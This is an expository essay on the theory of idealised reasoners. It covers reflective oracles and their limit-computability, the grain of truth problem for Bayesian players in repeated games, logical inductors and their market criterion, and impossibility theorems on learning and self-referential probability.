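For a finite set of queries, Nash's theorem is enough to prove that valid answers exist. Suppose there are $n$ queries, and the programs in them query the oracle only about one another, at most $B$ times each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with $n(2B+1)$ players in which every Nash equilibrium supplies valid answers to all the queries. Ten queries with up to five calls each lead to a game with 110 players, and finding an equilibrium of a game that size can be very hard.

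### Why limit-computability was a surprise

The fixed-point proof does not show how far a reflective oracle is from being computable, and there was reason to think it might be very far. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that query it, which none of the oracles in the arithmetical hierarchy can do. Wyeth and colleagues recall that the original construction seemed to involve a continuous hierarchy of oracles, and that the resulting probabilities might not have fallen anywhere in the arithmetical hierarchy.

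Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a halting oracle would be enough to compute it. A reflective oracle gives definite answers about what programs output, but those answers need not reveal which programs halt. Suppose the earlier program, which searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, outputs 1 if it finds one. If the search succeeds, the oracle must treat the output 1 as certain. If the search never ends, the definition still permits the oracle to do so, and the same answers are therefore valid in both cases.

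Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide the halting problem when given an arbitrary reflective oracle. If one could, it would also work with the limit-computable oracle. A second program could then use the first to calculate how that oracle would answer a query about the second program's own output, without making that query, and output the opposite. The second program would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

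Leike and colleagues approximate the limit-computable oracle by listing all possible queries and searching for consistent answers. At stage $k$ the search has a table of answers to the first $k$ queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects the table if an answer already conflicts with their output. Otherwise it looks for a compatible, slightly more precise table that also covers the next query, and backtracks if there is none. The fixed-point theorem has already shown that a complete oracle exists, so some tables can be extended for ever. Since there are only finitely many tables at each stage, each answer converges to a final value.

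The result makes a limit-computable ideal possible, but the search is infeasible in practice. There are more than $10^{30}$ possible tables for the first ten queries alone, and nothing indicates when the early answers have settled.

Unlike AIXI, an agent with a reflective oracle can choose exactly the best action and still be limit-computable, provided that its oracle is. Leike and Hutter could make AIXI limit-computable only by letting it choose an action slightly worse than the best, because no program can reliably detect a tie between actions. An agent with a reflective oracle doesn't need to detect ties. When two actions tie for best, its query falls exactly on the cut-off, where the oracle may give either answer, and both actions are optimal.

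Such an agent can also consider hypotheses that include agents as powerful as itself. Its class of environments contains everything that a program with access to the oracle can generate, after completion. The agent's own Bayesian mixture over that class belongs to the class, and so does the strategy that is optimal under the mixture. A world that contains another agent of the same kind is therefore also in the class and has positive weight.

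### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if they repeat a known game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them as they play, and always chooses what is best according to those beliefs. The theorem's one demanding condition is that each player's initial beliefs must contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

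The condition is hard to meet because the players choose their strategies in response to their beliefs. If all players spread their beliefs over a class of strategies, the best responses to those beliefs must also belong to the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class for which this is true.

A small class with this property is easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. One such class contains the strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever, including some that never defect first. A player who believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies has a best response in the same class, whatever probabilities it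 assigns to them. But Leike and colleagues point out that if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response can lie outside the class.

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight. A prior can give every computable strategy positive weight, but the best response to a mixture of them is generally uncomputable, as AIXI is. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Several impossibility theorems had made the problem look unsolvable, and it took 22 years to find a non-trivial class that works.

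Wyeth and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and take the class of all strategies that programs can compute with its help. This class includes every computable strategy. A program can list the whole class by going through all programs, because the oracle completes even those that never halt, so each one gives a proper strategy.

The mixture of these strategies must also be in the class. This is straightforward if the weights sum to 1, but Solomonoff-type weights sum to less, and a program can approach them only from below. To predict the next move, the program generating the mixture must divide by the probability it gave to the moves so far, which depends on its own completion. It gets this probability by querying the oracle about itself on shorter histories. The result may differ slightly from the intended mixture, but it still gives every strategy in the class positive weight. A player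 with these beliefs finds its best response by the method of comparison programs, so that response is also in the class.

Leike and colleagues had already announced a solution in 2016. They had constructed the class of environments and concentrated on players who do not know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Jessica Taylor from the earlier paper, write that it suggested Kalai and Lehrer's conditions could be met but did not prove this or explicitly construct the class of strategies. The 2016 paper also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. The new paper appeared online in August 2025. Wyeth described it in his announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, as a "journal version" of the old one, although no journal had yet published it.

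### Known and unknown games

What the players achieve depends on what they know at the start and how they choose.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and one another's strategies | Best responses | An exact Nash equilibrium exists, with optimal play even after moves that never occur |
| The game only | Bayes-optimal strategies, with beliefs over the whole class | If the game repeats for ever, play comes as close as one likes to an approximate equilibrium |
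| Neither | Bayes-optimal strategies | Play may never approach an equilibrium |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | The probability that each player is close to a best response tends to 1 |

In the second case, each player knows its own rewards for every combination of moves and sees what the others do. Wyeth and colleagues apply their theorem to matching pennies. If the players care almost only about the current round, they end up showing heads about half the time, without having been instructed to randomize. If the second player showed heads in two rounds out of three, the first would learn this and start showing heads, and the second would then learn to show tails. The players have nothing left to exploit only when neither move has an advantage, and the oracle's random answer then determines the move. A deterministic best response also always exists, but programs with access to the oracle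 may be unable to compute it.

This gives a reason to expect equilibrium play that classical game theory lacked. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start with an equilibrium strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who has seen an opponent mostly choose rock should choose paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to pick all three equally often. Under their theorem, learning eventually produces equilibrium play.

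The result fails if the players do not know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who do not know what they are playing, or even that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two-thirds of the rounds. The second always shows heads and wins one-third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each has a dogmatic prior that keeps it to its own routine for ever. Both give positive weight to the truth, so a grain of truth is not enough when the game is unknown.

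A second player that knew the rewards would avoid this particular trap, because it would know that tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. It could still have false beliefs about the first player, but none that would justify settling for a third.

In unknown games, Leike and colleagues and later Wyeth and colleagues replace Bayes-optimal choice with Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were real. It does this for long enough to cover most of the reward it still cares about, then draws again. The dogmatic agent gave odds of 100 to 1 to a world where pulling the right lever ends all reward. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs would draw some other world about once in every hundred draws. Eventually it would draw one where the right lever is better and pull it, and if a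 reward followed, it would rule out the punishing world.

With Thompson sampling, the players approach equilibrium in any computable game, repeated or not. But if the punishing world is real, the sampler will eventually pull the lever and lose everything. The theorem still holds in this case, because it compares a player with the best that anyone could do from the player's present position, and after an irreversible disaster all strategies do equally badly. The proof also requires a prior whose weights sum to 1 and can be computed to any chosen precision, which rules out an ordinary Solomonoff prior.

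### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify when the players are people.

The difficulty is that there are many reflective oracles. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and can pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. With some oracles both keep left, and with others both keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, they may crash even though each predicted the other perfectly by the standard of their own oracle. When players know one another's programs but the game has several equilibria, the shared oracle determines which one they play. This weakens Fallenstein and colleagues' claim to have provided a foundation for game theory, because their agents need no special list of players but do need a common source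 of answers that already contains the equilibrium.

The learning results depend less on this selection, because the players start out not knowing one another's strategies. But the results still require a shared oracle. A player with a different oracle might use a strategy that no program could compute with the first player's oracle. The first player's prior might then give that strategy no weight, in which case it would no longer contain a grain of truth.

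Some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. When a program never halts, the oracle can complete its output in any way. Some oracles' answers about such a program encode which other programs halt on every input, which is not limit-computable. Players could avoid these oracles by agreeing on the one that the 2016 search approximates, but they would also have to agree on the order in which the search lists queries and tries answers, since a different order could lead to a different oracle.

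Wyeth and colleagues suggest a few settings where a common oracle is more plausible. A single agent that predicts its own future actions, as in the Self-AIXI proposal, can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. More speculatively, they mention members of a common culture and the parts of a single mind. They also ask how much the choice of oracle matters. Every reflective oracle can generate all the probability distributions that an ordinary program can compute to any chosen precision, but nobody knows whether there are any others that every reflective oracle can generate.

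## Logical inductors and beliefs about unproved mathematics

Unlike real reasoners, AIXI and the players who share a reflective oracle never run out of time to work out what a hypothesis implies, though they may not know which world they are in. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π. Nobody has the resources to compute it, and most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. But the digit has a definite value, not a random one, and mathematicians have not even proved that all ten digits occur equally often in π.

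Ordinary probability theory does not allow for doubt about mathematical facts. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if a particular digit of √10 is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call doubt about such facts logical uncertainty. It should change with thought alone, whereas doubt about an unseen coin toss is empirical, and no amount of thinking will remove it. In their example, the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 starts at 10 per cent, falls to 1 per cent after a day's thought and is 0 in the limit.

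### The criterion

In Garrabrant and colleagues' market, a share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. Meanwhile, a deductive process adds theorems to a list. In the standard example, the list on day $n$ contains every sentence that can be proved in at most $n$ characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

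A trader is a program that outputs a strategy each day. A strategy is a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. Its orders must change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells above 50 cents must gradually reduce its purchases to zero as the price rises to 50 cents.

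To decide whether a trader is beating the market, we have to value shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false, makes every theorem on the list true, and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\}$$

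has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $T_i$ stands for the shares and cash that change hands on day $i$, and $\mathbb{W}(\ldots)$ for the value of the trader's total holdings in the world $\mathbb{W}$. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. The axioms can neither prove nor disprove either sentence, but they prove that at least one is true. Once the list includes that theorem, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead.

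The lower bound excludes traders who double their stake after every loss, since their possible losses have no limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the relevant traders as having "finite risk tolerance".

The criterion weakens an older one. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem the reasoner does not can construct a Dutch book, so only a reasoner who knows every theorem is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against efficient bookmakers and allow the reasoner to lose a limited amount.

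### A trader that buys a theorem when it is cheap

Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" joins the list of theorems on day 10, but the market keeps its price at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day from day 10 onwards. Each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk. After a thousand days of trading it is 500 dollars ahead, and its gains grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep this price.

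A trader can also exploit the market if the price approaches a dollar too slowly. Suppose the price falls short by $1/n$ of a dollar on day $n$, which is 10 cents on day 10 and 1 cent on day 100. The gap shrinks to zero, but the sum $1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + \cdots$ grows without limit, so the same trader still exploits the market. If the gap is $1/n^2$, this trader's total gain is finite, but another trader can buy $n$ shares on day $n$ and gain $1/n$ of a dollar that day. The criterion requires that neither trader can exploit the market, so it excludes both sequences of prices.

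The logical induction criterion does not determine the price on any particular day. If a logical inductor were changed so that every price was zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from one day of bad prices.

These traders act after the proof has appeared, when anyone could look up the answer. The criterion has more interesting effects on theorems that are easy to state but slow to prove. Suppose a program takes a very long time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove that it always does. For any particular input $n$, the sentence "on input $n$ the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but that proof may not appear until long after day $n$.

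If the market always prices the $n$th sentence at 80 cents on day $n$, a trader can buy a share in the third sentence on day 3 and wait. When the proof appears, say on day 1,000, the trader has made 20 cents. It then buys a share in the thousandth sentence and waits again. The trader holds only one share at a time, so its risk is small, but its profits add up without limit. The same strategy works whenever these prices keep falling below some fixed level under a dollar. The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ must therefore converge to a dollar, even if the proofs take longer and longer to appear.

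Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones before he could verify them. But the trader's profits may come very slowly, and the criterion sets no deadline for the prices to be right.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process by constructing one. The algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can determine in general which programs are efficient, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. Each day it runs the program up to its limit, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade.

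Next, the algorithm gives the traders budgets. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, but nobody knows that limit in advance, so the algorithm makes copies of each trader, one for every whole-dollar budget. If an order could cost a copy more than it has left in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down. Past profits increase a copy's budget, which gives traders with a good record more influence on prices.

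The algorithm then combines all these copies into one large trader. The copy of the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars gets weight $2^{-k-b}$, and only the first $n$ traders take part on day $n$. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than 2 dollars. If any single trader could make unlimited gains, so could the combined one, because the others' limited losses could not cancel those gains. The algorithm therefore only needs to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

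To find such prices, Garrabrant and colleagues use a map that adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader would order at that price, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. If the trader orders $3(0.6-p)$ shares of a single sentence at price $p$, the only fixed point is 60 cents, where it orders nothing. If it orders one share at every price, the only fixed point is a dollar. In general, at a fixed point the trader either makes no trade in a sentence, buys it at a dollar or sells it at zero, so it cannot make a profit in any world.

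The algorithm looks for a good approximation by trying lists of fractions until one limits the combined trader's gain on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. The gains over all days total at most a dollar, so neither the combined trader nor any trader within it can exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a Solomonoff-style method because it combines a list of programs with ever smaller weights. But a hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to predict everything, while a trader can limit its bets to what it predicts well. Suppose the even-numbered digits of a binary sequence are all 1, the odd-numbered ones follow no computable rule, and a mixture contains two hypotheses. One predicts the even digits perfectly and treats the odd ones as coin tosses. The other somehow predicts all the odd digits and most of the even ones correctly, but assigns a probability of only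 10 per cent to the correct value, 1, at every fourth even digit.

In each block of eight digits, the first hypothesis gives the actual digits a probability of 1/16 and the second gives them 1/10, so the second's weight relative to the first grows by a factor of 1.6 per block. Eventually the mixture predicts a 0 at every fourth even digit, and it keeps doing so although it is wrong each time. In a market with these prices, a trader that bets only on even digits would make 90 cents each time, so a logical inductor's prices could not stay at these values. The mixture fails because neither hypothesis is completely right. This is normal in mathematics, because no efficient trader can predict every theorem.

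### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property.

| Property | What holds | The trader that would otherwise profit |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence approaches a limit | Buys whenever the price falls below, say, 40 cents and sells when it rises above 60 |
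| Coherence in the limit | The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem | If A and B exclude each other but "A or B" costs less than A and B together, buys "A or B" and sells the other two |
| Learning before proof | For theorems that a program can list quickly, the price of the $n$th on day $n$ approaches a dollar | Buys an underpriced theorem, waits for the proof and repeats |
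| Calibration | About 80 per cent of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true, if the proportion settles down | Buys at that price if more of them are true, and sells if fewer are |
| Statistical patterns | Claims that remote digits of π are 7 cost about 10 cents, if no efficient method predicts the digits better | Buys all such claims if they are too cheap, and sells them if they are too dear |
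| Open-mindedness | If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1 | As the price falls towards 0, spends 50 cents on one share, 25 on the next, then 12.5, and so on |
| Trust in future beliefs | Today's price is close to the later price that the market expects today | If the expected price is higher, buys the sentence, sells a claim to its later price, and eventually sells the sentence to pay that claim |

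These are sketches. The full proofs replace abrupt decisions with continuous ones and also limit the trader's risk. A trader that buys 10 shares in the first dip, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third may profit every time, but its possible losses keep growing, so it does not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the full proof of convergence never holds more than one share.

The condition on calibration is needed because the proportion of true sentences does not always settle down. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. If no one can predict these digits, 50 cents is the right price for every sentence. But by the end of each block, that block contains about nine-tenths of all the sentences so far, so the proportion of true ones swings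 between more than 90 per cent and less than 10 per cent. The market then looks badly calibrated most of the time, although no efficient trader could have done better. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a firmer result, that the average error tends to zero, for predictions spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due.

Open-mindedness also has a numerical form, in which any sentence that the axioms do not refute has a limiting price of at least $C\cdot 2^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and $C$ is a positive constant. If symbols that the axioms leave undefined stand for data, the limiting prices can also predict observations, and they give every finite string of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a Solomonoff mixture gives it. The mixture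 has no such guarantee relative to the limiting prices, because they give some strings far more probability than it does.

Trust in future beliefs also applies to conditional beliefs. A sentence's price today, conditional on its price being above 95 cents on some later day, should be at least about 95 cents. This might seem to invite paradox, because a sentence can refer to its own price. An example is "my price on day $n$ is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents that day, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar, and otherwise the share is worth nothing.

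A reflective oracle handles a contrary program by randomizing. The algorithm can't do this because its prices are deterministic, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day $n$ converges to 80 cents as $n$ grows. The price gets so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The limiting price of the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is therefore below a dollar. A weaker claim is that no proof of a contradiction has $f(n)$ symbols or fewer, where $f$ is any computable function, however fast it grows. The price of this claim on day $n$ converges to a dollar. The reasoner comes to expect that no search of any specified length will find a contradiction, but never becomes certain that there is none.

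### Computable prices with an uncomputable limit

A program can calculate any day's prices exactly. The limiting prices are only limit-computable, with the daily prices as the successive guesses. If a program could compute the limiting prices to any chosen precision, it could decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic. It would search for a proof of a sentence while calculating its limiting price ever more closely. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below a dollar, and the calculation eventually shows this. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems, so none can compute the limiting prices.

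The limiting prices are not lower semicomputable either. If they were, an algorithm could approximate the limits for a sentence and its negation from below. Those two limits add up to a dollar, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and both limits would be computable.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give the algorithm's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The algorithm still needs an enormous amount of computation, and they call it "ultimately impractical". There are more than $10^{40}$ ways to price just 20 sentences to the nearest cent, and the search may have to check each candidate in about a million worlds, one for each way of labelling the sentences true or false. As the days pass, more traders join and the permitted error shrinks.

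*Logical Induction* limits traders to polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit, such as time proportional to $n^2$, would make the prices faster to compute, but they might then fail to reflect patterns that only slower traders can find. Removing the time limit would allow every computable trader, but would make the market itself uncomputable. Even then, prices would not become correct at once, because a trader with a limited budget can't buy enough shares to correct every price on the first day.

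### Disputes about the criterion

Some mathematicians doubted that the criterion captures how people come to believe a conjecture. In the discussion of Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield emphasised analogy. Leonhard Euler, for example, treated (sin *x*)/*x* as if it were a polynomial to find the sum of the reciprocals of the squares, long before anyone could justify the step. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, replied that a logical inductor detects some analogies. If a program can quickly list two series of hard statements, and corresponding statements are usually both true or both false, the prices will come to reflect this. Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take such a form.

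Shulman's doubt seems justified, because the guarantee requires infinitely many matching statements and Euler had only one striking resemblance. Benson-Tilsen also argued that if mathematicians have an efficient procedure for making good guesses, one of the traders uses it, so the prices must eventually be at least as accurate as the procedure's predictions. That is probably right, but it doesn't identify the procedure.

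The algorithm also has no way to focus its computation on a chosen question, whereas a mathematician who needs to know whether a lemma is true can look for evidence about that lemma. The criterion concerns only belief, but the later theory of bounded rational inductive agents applies similar ideas to decisions.

Another criticism is that the limiting prices do not satisfy the criterion. If a reasoner could post them every day, an efficient trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk. The algorithm avoids this by setting each day's prices after inspecting the traders' strategies, which fixed prices cannot take into account. The result is still strange, since one would expect learning to lead towards beliefs that count as rational. A defender of the theory called it puzzling but far from damning, and pointed out that a logical inductor does trust its later prices more than its present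 ones.

The same defender described a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. According to unpublished work that the defender cited from memory, the change matters less than it appears to, because any pricing rule that satisfies the weaker criterion for every possible list of theorems also satisfies the original one for every list. Constant prices can satisfy the weaker criterion only for a particular list, and whoever chose them would need to know in advance which theorems that list would eventually include.

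For this reason, the defender thinks the 2016 paper should have made universality part of the definition. This seems right, because a market designed for one list of theorems could satisfy the original criterion through advance knowledge of that list instead of learning. The 2016 algorithm would still qualify, since it works with any list and on each day uses only the theorems that have already appeared. The claim that the two universal criteria coincide is less secure, because the defender had not yet written up the proof when another reader asked for it.

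Many different logical inductors satisfy the universal criterion, because the algorithm's early prices depend on the order in which it lists traders. AIXI similarly depends on the choice of universal machine, and a bad choice can stop it from ever trying the better lever. A logical inductor is at less risk of this because new theorems join the list of proved theorems whatever its prices, so a trader that has bet correctly on them can always collect its winnings.

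## What an existence proof shows about a list of requirements

The number 2 is both even and prime. Although it is an untypical prime, this one example proves that the requirements "even" and "prime" do not contradict each other. Adding the requirement "greater than 2" makes the list impossible to satisfy, because any larger even number is divisible by 2 as well as by 1 and itself.

An existence construction shows that a single reasoner can meet every requirement on a list. Garrabrant and colleagues' market algorithm, for example, proves that one reasoner can have all the properties of a logical inductor. Such a proof adds little when nobody suspected that the requirements conflicted, and it adds most when an impossibility theorem seemed to rule the combination out. In that case, the construction must violate one of the theorem's assumptions, and theorists can ask whether that assumption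 was desirable.

### Learning to predict a player who is also learning

In papers of 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar proved that four requirements on a class of strategies for a repeated game cannot all hold. Wyeth and colleagues state them roughly as follows:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class contains simple variants of each of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the names of the moves swapped.
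- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomizes, the class also contains a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

Nachbar's theorem covers games in which no move is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player can guarantee more by seeing the opponent's move before choosing. Matching pennies is such a game, since a player who sees the other coin first can always win. The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always scores higher within a round, so it does not conflict with the small class of strategies that solves the grain of truth problem for that game.

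The requirements conflict in matching pennies. Consistency guarantees the first player a nearly best strategy in the class, and purity guarantees a deterministic version that cannot be much worse. Symmetry implies that the class also contains the strategy that always shows the opposite face from this deterministic one. If the second player uses it, the first loses every round. But learnability implies that the first player comes to predict the second player's coin and could win by matching it, so the deterministic strategy was not nearly best after all.

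The class that Wyeth and colleagues build with a reflective oracle meets every requirement except purity. To prove that purity fails, they list all programs as $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ and describe a contrary strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about $T_t$ at 1/2 and makes the opposite move. If $T_t$ is deterministic, the contrary strategy gives zero probability to the move that $T_t$ makes in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so none of them can replace the contrary strategy in every round.

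Requiring purity looked harmless because the randomness in a strategy is normally easy to remove by always making the move it gives the higher probability. With a reflective oracle, this fails at exact ties, where the oracle's answer is itself random. Giving up purity seems a small loss, since the only equilibrium of matching pennies is random, and someone who wants players to reach it has little reason to insist on a deterministic substitute.

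Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young published a different impossibility theorem in 2001. They add a small random amount to the players' rewards. Suppose the first player in matching pennies gets 1.01 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails. It is indifferent between its moves only if it believes the second player will play heads with a probability of exactly 100/201. With any other belief, it has a strictly better move and will not randomize. Because the added amount is drawn from a continuous range of real numbers, the chance that the player's belief exactly equals the required value is zero. Rational players therefore almost never randomize, and if they play deterministically, they either fail to predict each other or pass up an easy win.

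Wyeth and colleagues' construction drops the assumption that rewards can be arbitrary real numbers. A program has to generate them, and there are only countably many programs. With such rewards, the tie is no longer a coincidence. The oracle determines how to complete the output of programs that never halt. Those programs carry weight in the players' beliefs, so the oracle can adjust the beliefs until the two moves are worth exactly the same.

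This concession is larger than the one about purity. With probability 1, no program can compute a number drawn from a continuous range, so the construction covers only cases that Foster and Young's theorem already excluded as having probability zero. The two results are compatible. Someone who thinks real rewards include unpredictable noise can accept the whole construction and still expect Foster and Young's players to fail.

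### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a formula that applies to exactly the true sentences of that language. If it did, one could write a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is not true, which is the liar paradox. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists the standard responses, which are to define the truth of each language only in a richer language or to let some sentences be neither true nor false. The second response leaves a great many ordinary properties undefined along with the paradoxes.

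Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a third response in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a later version of MIRI's draft. They replaced truth with a reasoner's own probabilities, and argued that this sacrifices little because a reasoner is uncertain about most meaningful claims anyway.

But probabilities can lead to the same paradox. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if she is less than 50 per cent confident that she will be promoted, and Alice cannot hide how confident she is. Suppose she knows all this, and also knows her own degree of confidence exactly. Then no degree of confidence is stable. If it is below 50 per cent, she can infer that she will be promoted, so it should be 100 per cent. If it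 is 50 per cent or more, she can infer that she will not be promoted, so it should be 0.

Exact self-knowledge can be written as a condition on the reasoner's probabilities $P$. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\iff\;P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1.$$

The corner marks turn the sentence into a name for itself, so that another sentence can mention it. Alice's case shows that no coherent $P$ satisfies this condition. Christiano and his colleagues keep only the implication from left to right:

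$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1.$$

Alice's confidence must now be exactly 50 per cent. She is certain that it lies between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, and within any narrower range around 50, but she is not certain that it is exactly 50. She thinks it as likely as not that her confidence is below 50 per cent by less than any fraction she can name, in which case she will be promoted. This infinitesimal doubt prevents the paradox.

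Christiano and his colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also yields reflective oracles, to prove that suitable probabilities exist. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the argument. Any coherent assignment of probabilities makes certain interval statements true, such as "the probability of $\varphi$ is between 0.2 and 0.3". The proof matches each assignment with the set of all coherent assignments that give those statements probability 1. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to the true interval statements about its own probabilities, as required. The proof does not provide a method for computing this assignment.

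A reasoner can satisfy the weaker condition, but the list becomes inconsistent again if the reasoner must also be certain that it does. Suppose the boss will promote Alice if and only if she is less than completely certain of it. The weaker condition forces her confidence to 100 per cent, so she is also certain that her confidence is below 100 per cent. This is odd but consistent. If she also knew that her beliefs were coherent and met the condition, she could reason that because her confidence is below 100 per cent, she must be certain that it is, and therefore certain of the promotion. She would then be certain both that her confidence is below 100 per cent and that it is 100 per cent.

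Other theorists relax a different requirement. Campbell-Moore finds the interval result interesting but prefers to restate the principle of self-knowledge using a truth predicate. In one of her constructions, some sentences get a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and "the liar sentence is true or it is not" no longer gets probability 1. Another keeps classical logic and ordinary probability but requires an endless series of interpretations, none of them clearly the correct one. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) describes a similar choice between two families of theories of truth. One gives up the principle that whatever the theory counts as true is so, and the other gives up the rule that one may count as true whatever one can prove. An existence proof therefore shows that a particular shortened list of requirements is consistent, but it can't show that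 the theorist dropped the right requirement.

### How the answer depends on the objects allowed

A list of requirements may be one that only uncomputable objects can meet. The standard example comes from Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam showed that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence.

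Suppose a program reads the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and outputs a probability that the next symbol is 1. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence in which it never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. At each step, we run the predictor on the symbols so far and write 0 if it gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Since the predictor is a program, the procedure that writes the sequence is also a program.

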